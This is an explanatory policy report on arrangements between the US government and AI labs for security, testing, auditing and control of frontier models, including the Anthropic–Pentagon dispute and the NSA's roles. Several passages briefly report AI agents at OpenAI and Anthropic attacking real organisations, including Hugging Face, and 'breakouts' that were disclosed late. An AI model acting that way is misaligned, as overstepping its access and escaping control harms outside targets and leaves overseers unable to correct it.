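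AISI told Burnham in November that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government that took over a lab would use the same techniques, and it would know less about the model unless the lab's researchers joined it. A lab working without government control knows its model better, but it also has a release date to meet.

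The labs' expertise has let them explain their failures within weeks and fix some of them, but it has not ensured that they foresee the next one. Nor has it ensured that their staff stop a test that is going wrong without waiting to understand the problem, as OpenAI's staff could have done on 27 June.

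## Arrangements that combine company expertise with state security

Most of the experts quoted so far want companies to keep doing the research while the state supplies intelligence, tests models, sets legal duties or guards the buildings. These arrangements differ mainly in how much control passes to the state. A government could also take over completely, as Aschenbrenner expects.

| Arrangement | What the state gains | Weakness it addresses | Position in December 2026 |
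|---|---|---|---|
| Help for willing labs | No control | Labs lack current intelligence about spies | Ordered in June |
| Outside auditors and evaluators | A public promise | Labs check their own work | Accord signed in September; auditors due by 31 December |
| Government testing before release | An early look at the model | Labs lack classified knowledge about weapons and hacking | Voluntary testing under way |
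| Security duties in law | Power to fine | Competing labs underinvest | Laws in the EU and California |
| Cleared staff and high-security sites | A say over who works on the model | Insiders and state spies | Sites planned for agencies' own use |
| Public-private project | A share in running the research | Races between labs, and all of the above | Proposed |

### Help for companies that want it

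On 5 June 2026 President Trump told his security agencies to offer labs much of the help that critics said they lacked. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the intelligence community until 3 October to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The help could include intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, assistance with vetting staff, security research that companies can't do alone and better protection for data centres. Labs could also get the kind of technical support that agencies give defence contractors.

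Labs can't buy current intelligence, even by hiring former officers. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among their priorities, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. They ranked joint public-private investment in security sixth. Three of the researchers work at Irregular, which disclosed that it could profit from the recommendations on partnerships and audits.

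Help with vetting would be harder to use. If an agency advises a lab not to hire someone but can't explain why because the evidence is secret, the lab can't check the advice and the applicant can't correct it, whereas someone applying for a clearance can at least contest a refusal. If the warnings mostly concerned foreigners, the lab might also face claims of discrimination.

Voluntary help also does nothing for labs that decline it. Suppose five labs each have the illustrative 5% yearly chance of a leak, and government help halves that risk. The chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 23% to 12% if all five accept help, but only to 16% if three do.

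The memorandum requires no public report on these partnerships, so outsiders can't easily tell which companies accepted or what they received. The clearest public activity on the subject was the September advisory on distillation by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, though the agencies may have planned it independently of the memorandum. After the deadline, experts the Financial Times consulted were still asking the labs to work more closely with the government. The security ratings reported in December don't show whether the partnerships failed, because two months is too short to rebuild a lab's defences.

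The exchange of information also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies whose defensive monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The act was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If Congress let it lapse, company lawyers would have a reason to advise against sharing, whatever the president had ordered.

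### Auditors and evaluators inside the labs

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An external auditor and a committee of the board then check the company.

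The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start a month before the company has standards to audit against. The board committees only "aim to" meet by the end of January.

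The Accord addresses the failures of the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their agents had attacked real organisations. It does much less to stop spies from stealing model weights. The controls that the White House described in December are meant to stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly, and none of the announced dates concerns protecting weights.

The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits and punishes fraudulent ones. Trump described the Accord as "self-policing". Embarrassment is the main thing holding companies to it, since a company that drops out has to explain why.

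An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a lab for weeks or longer and sees its internal models and records. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has backed this kind of access, and a METR employee did a short version of it by spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. Continuous presence matters because short visits can miss problems. OpenAI's agents misbehaved for about ten weeks in the spring and summer of 2026, so an auditor who visited for one randomly chosen week a year would have had about a 20% chance of being there while it happened.

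OpenAI's own staff noticed the agents' messages in May and saw an alert in June, but the test continued. An embedded evaluator would have helped only if they had the power to stop the test or someone outside the company to call. A foreign service could also recruit the evaluator, so the lab would have to vet evaluators as strictly as its own engineers.

The government has begun working on how AI incidents should be reported. Jay Clayton, chair of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said after its first meeting in October that it had set up a committee on reporting and response, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. By November the force's vice-chair, Emil Michael, was describing progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. CNA noted that AI firms had often disclosed their agents'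 breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

### Government testing before release

By May 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Some of those models have never been released. CAISI's testers can draw on classified weapons knowledge that the labs lack.

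On 2 June Trump added a second channel, run largely by the NSA. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the agency designs classified tests of hacking ability, and its director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. This would give the government a regular say in decisions like Anthropic's choice of organisations to receive Mythos Preview, which the White House disputed only after Anthropic had made it.

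The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that the label itself isn't voluntary, because the NSA applies it "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right, but the order attaches no penalty to the label. His objection would become serious if officials later used the label for something compulsory, such as deciding which models need an export licence.

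Officials finalised the framework for testing AI models in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not confirm that any company had started providing models under the order, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

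Testing before release also leaves large gaps. The White House excluded open-weight models. A 30-day window before release would not have covered the research model whose agents attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Anthropic's Model 2 was in the same position while only staff could use it. A rule that took effect when a company first used a model internally would cover both, but it would also extend to the company's research.

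Access can also create a security risk, depending on the form it takes. If the NSA uses the model through the company's servers, the company can monitor the requests and cut off the connection. If the agency runs a copy inside a government system, spies have another set of weights to steal. The order calls for protections against hacking and insiders during the tests, which suggests that its drafters saw this risk.

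Classified testing can also leave the public with less information. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to ask about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI and AISI did publish a joint assessment that year of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Customers and researchers would lose more if CAISI stopped publishing its findings on American models, since they would again be relying on what the companies say about their own models.

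Industry's main objection is the delay. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that he did so after calls from David Sacks and other figures in the industry. Thirty days is about a quarter of the four-month lead that closed models have over open ones. But the lab loses only a month of sales and almost no research time, because its researchers can go on training the next model during the test.

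### Security duties in law

Voluntary arrangements leave in place the competitive pressure that worried Aschenbrenner. A legal minimum for security would relieve some of that pressure, because every lab would have to pay to meet it. The European Union and California both have laws that cover lab security, but neither law requires labs to meet a particular level on RAND's scale.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment it runs on. Companies can demonstrate this by following a code of practice published in July 2025. A draft from that March set RAND's SL3, or its equivalent, as the minimum. In the final version, each company sets its own security goal, which must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Those are roughly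 the attackers in RAND's definition of SL3, but the company decides what is enough to stop them. The code includes background checks for people who might reach unreleased weights. It exempts any model weaker than one already available for download.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish a document explaining, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to do what the document says. A company can therefore comply by writing a modest plan and carrying it out. The fine is also small for firms of this size, since Anthropic spends $1 million on staff in under an hour and a half.

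The two laws differ most on whether a lab must report a theft it discovers. Under the EU code, a company must report a serious breach, such as the copying of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. In California it has to report stolen weights only if the theft led to death or injury. The European rule would be valuable even if it prevented no thefts, because a lab that discovers one has to tell someone outside the company. The rule doesn't require the AI Office to tell the public, so a lack of news reports would still be little evidence that no thefts had happened.

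A law that did specify a security level would need inspectors who could tell whether a lab had reached it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines how a government could phase in such a system. Companies would first report their security measures, and the rules would tighten as models became more capable, with intelligence agencies advising the labs at SL4 and SL5. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for the largest training runs. This penalty is much stronger than California's fine, but it works only as long as officials know where the chips are.

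### Cleared staff and sealed sites

No private lab is known to run a site that meets SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. Trump's June memorandum called for a plan by 3 September to give the national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security AI computing facilities. The facilities depend on money from Congress. They are meant for the agencies' own work, but a lab could in principle keep its best model at one.

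Such a lab wouldn't need clearances for everyone. It might keep its most capable model on an isolated network that only 50 cleared people could use, while the rest of its 5,000 staff continued to work on models for the public. Ideas and code could enter the network freely, but anything leaving it would need a review. This would protect the model against hackers and most insiders, but the public models would remain as exposed to distillation as they are now.

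The isolation would slow research, as it would at any lab that tried it on its own. Requiring clearances would also exclude foreign researchers. If 20 of the 50 people who know the model best are not American citizens, the lab would have to replace them or persuade the government to make exceptions. At the late-2025 average for contractors, each replacement would wait about 227 days for a clearance. Meanwhile, the 20 might take their knowledge to a competitor.

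Some campaigners want scrutiny to go well beyond a small group. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, which wants democratic oversight of AI, called foreign nationals' access to the labs' secrets a national security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. She reasonably pointed out that a spy can learn a lot from a company's projects and partners without stealing a model. But protecting that information would mean vetting nearly everyone, which brings back the false alarms of mass screening.

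A tamper-resistant module for storing weights could reduce the number of people a lab has to vet, if no employee can extract the weights from it. A foreign researcher could then work with the model without being able to take the weights, but would still learn the algorithmic insights. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked such a module eighth in importance and chips that protect weights during use fourth.

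### The nuclear laboratories and a shared project

The United States has combined outside scientists with state secrecy at its nuclear weapons laboratories since 1943. The government owns the sites, decides what work they do and controls clearances, while a contractor runs each laboratory and employs its scientists. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 and now runs it with partners. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. Contractors don't have to follow civil-service pay scales, which helps them recruit.

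The nuclear weapons laboratories also show that tight secrecy doesn't require a single project. The United States has had a second design laboratory, at Livermore, since 1952, and it and Los Alamos review each other's weapons. Two cleared AI projects could check each other's models in the same way, which would preserve some of the independence lost in a merger.

This arrangement has lost secrets too. Klaus Fuchs spied at Los Alamos. In 2006 police searching a home for drugs found classified documents that a contract worker had taken from the laboratory. Strict security has also disrupted work. In 2004 the director stopped work at Los Alamos, some of it for months, because two computer disks were reported missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.

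A weapons laboratory can seal itself off because it works for the government and sells nothing to the public, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models to fund the next ones. A government that closed their public services would have to replace that income, and Anthropic's long-term purchases and leases alone total $900.9 billion. It would also deprive hospitals, researchers and ordinary businesses of the models.

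Belfield proposes a partnership jointly owned by companies, the United States and its allies. It would begin as a pilot, grow if the pilot worked and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects, concentrating the largest training runs at heavily protected sites. Access to scarce chips would be the reason to join. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by big technology companies or a single state. If the partners accepted each other's clearances, it might also keep more foreign researchers than a purely American project, though Chinese researchers would probably still be excluded.

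Nobody has built a shared project of this kind. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power, and he accepts that the case for the project would be much weaker otherwise. Open-weight models trail the leaders by months, partly because of distillation, which is a reason for caution about that assumption. A shared project could end the race among its members, but it would still have to sell or share its models carefully enough that outsiders couldn't copy them.

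### When a company refuses the state's terms

Unless the government compels a company to cooperate, the two sides must agree on terms, and early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. During a renegotiation, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, according to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official.

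The Pentagon turned to other suppliers and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic's models from military workflows, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was still unresolved in late August.

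Yet the government kept using the company's best model. In April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview despite the blacklist. By August the agency was trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Defense One. Earlier that summer, parts of the NSA had temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in the dispute over the Commerce Department's June letter.

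Trump tried to prevent a repeat with his June memorandum. It requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Officials can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, for example for testing or sharing threat intelligence. If agencies treat protection against spies as part of the same relationship, a company could need permission every year to keep it. That would help foreign intelligence services, whichever side was right about the weapons.

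The dispute also shows why the degree of government control matters. Anthropic could refuse because it owned its model, ran its own computers and had other customers. A lab would find refusal much harder if its best model sat at a government site and its staff needed government clearances, since officials could stop them from coming to work. People who think elected governments should decide how armies use AI would see that as an advantage, while those who fear unlawful surveillance would see it as the loss of a check.

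### The NSA as protector, tester and customer

Under the two June documents, the NSA would help guard the labs, decide which models count as covered, test them and use them. These jobs conflict because the NSA can use unknown software flaws to break into foreign networks, which gives it a reason to keep secret the flaws a model finds. It kept EternalBlue secret for years. Early access would give the NSA up to a month to look for flaws before the model reaches the partners who would repair them.

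Trump's June order also created a clearinghouse, formed by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA with industry, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The access agreements can restrict how the government uses a model. But the order does not require the NSA to pass on every flaw it finds, and the companies that need the agency's protection are in a weak position to demand that it do so.

Companies also gain power from the relationship. A lab with cleared staff, secret briefings and defence contracts has an advantage that a newcomer can't buy, and its government customers have a reason to go easy on it. The June memorandum partly guards against this by telling agencies to buy from several suppliers. That keeps the government from depending on one company, though the same few labs would still divide most of the work.

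In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, wrote that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but the executive branch initially decides what "unlawful" means, which was close to the central issue in the dispute with Anthropic. Kosiba said that people at the NSA will always check that its use of AI complies with the law.

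Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits by writing the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the annual defence and intelligence legislation. A company could then cooperate on security without negotiating the limits itself. Horowitz also wants Congress involved, but he reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets.
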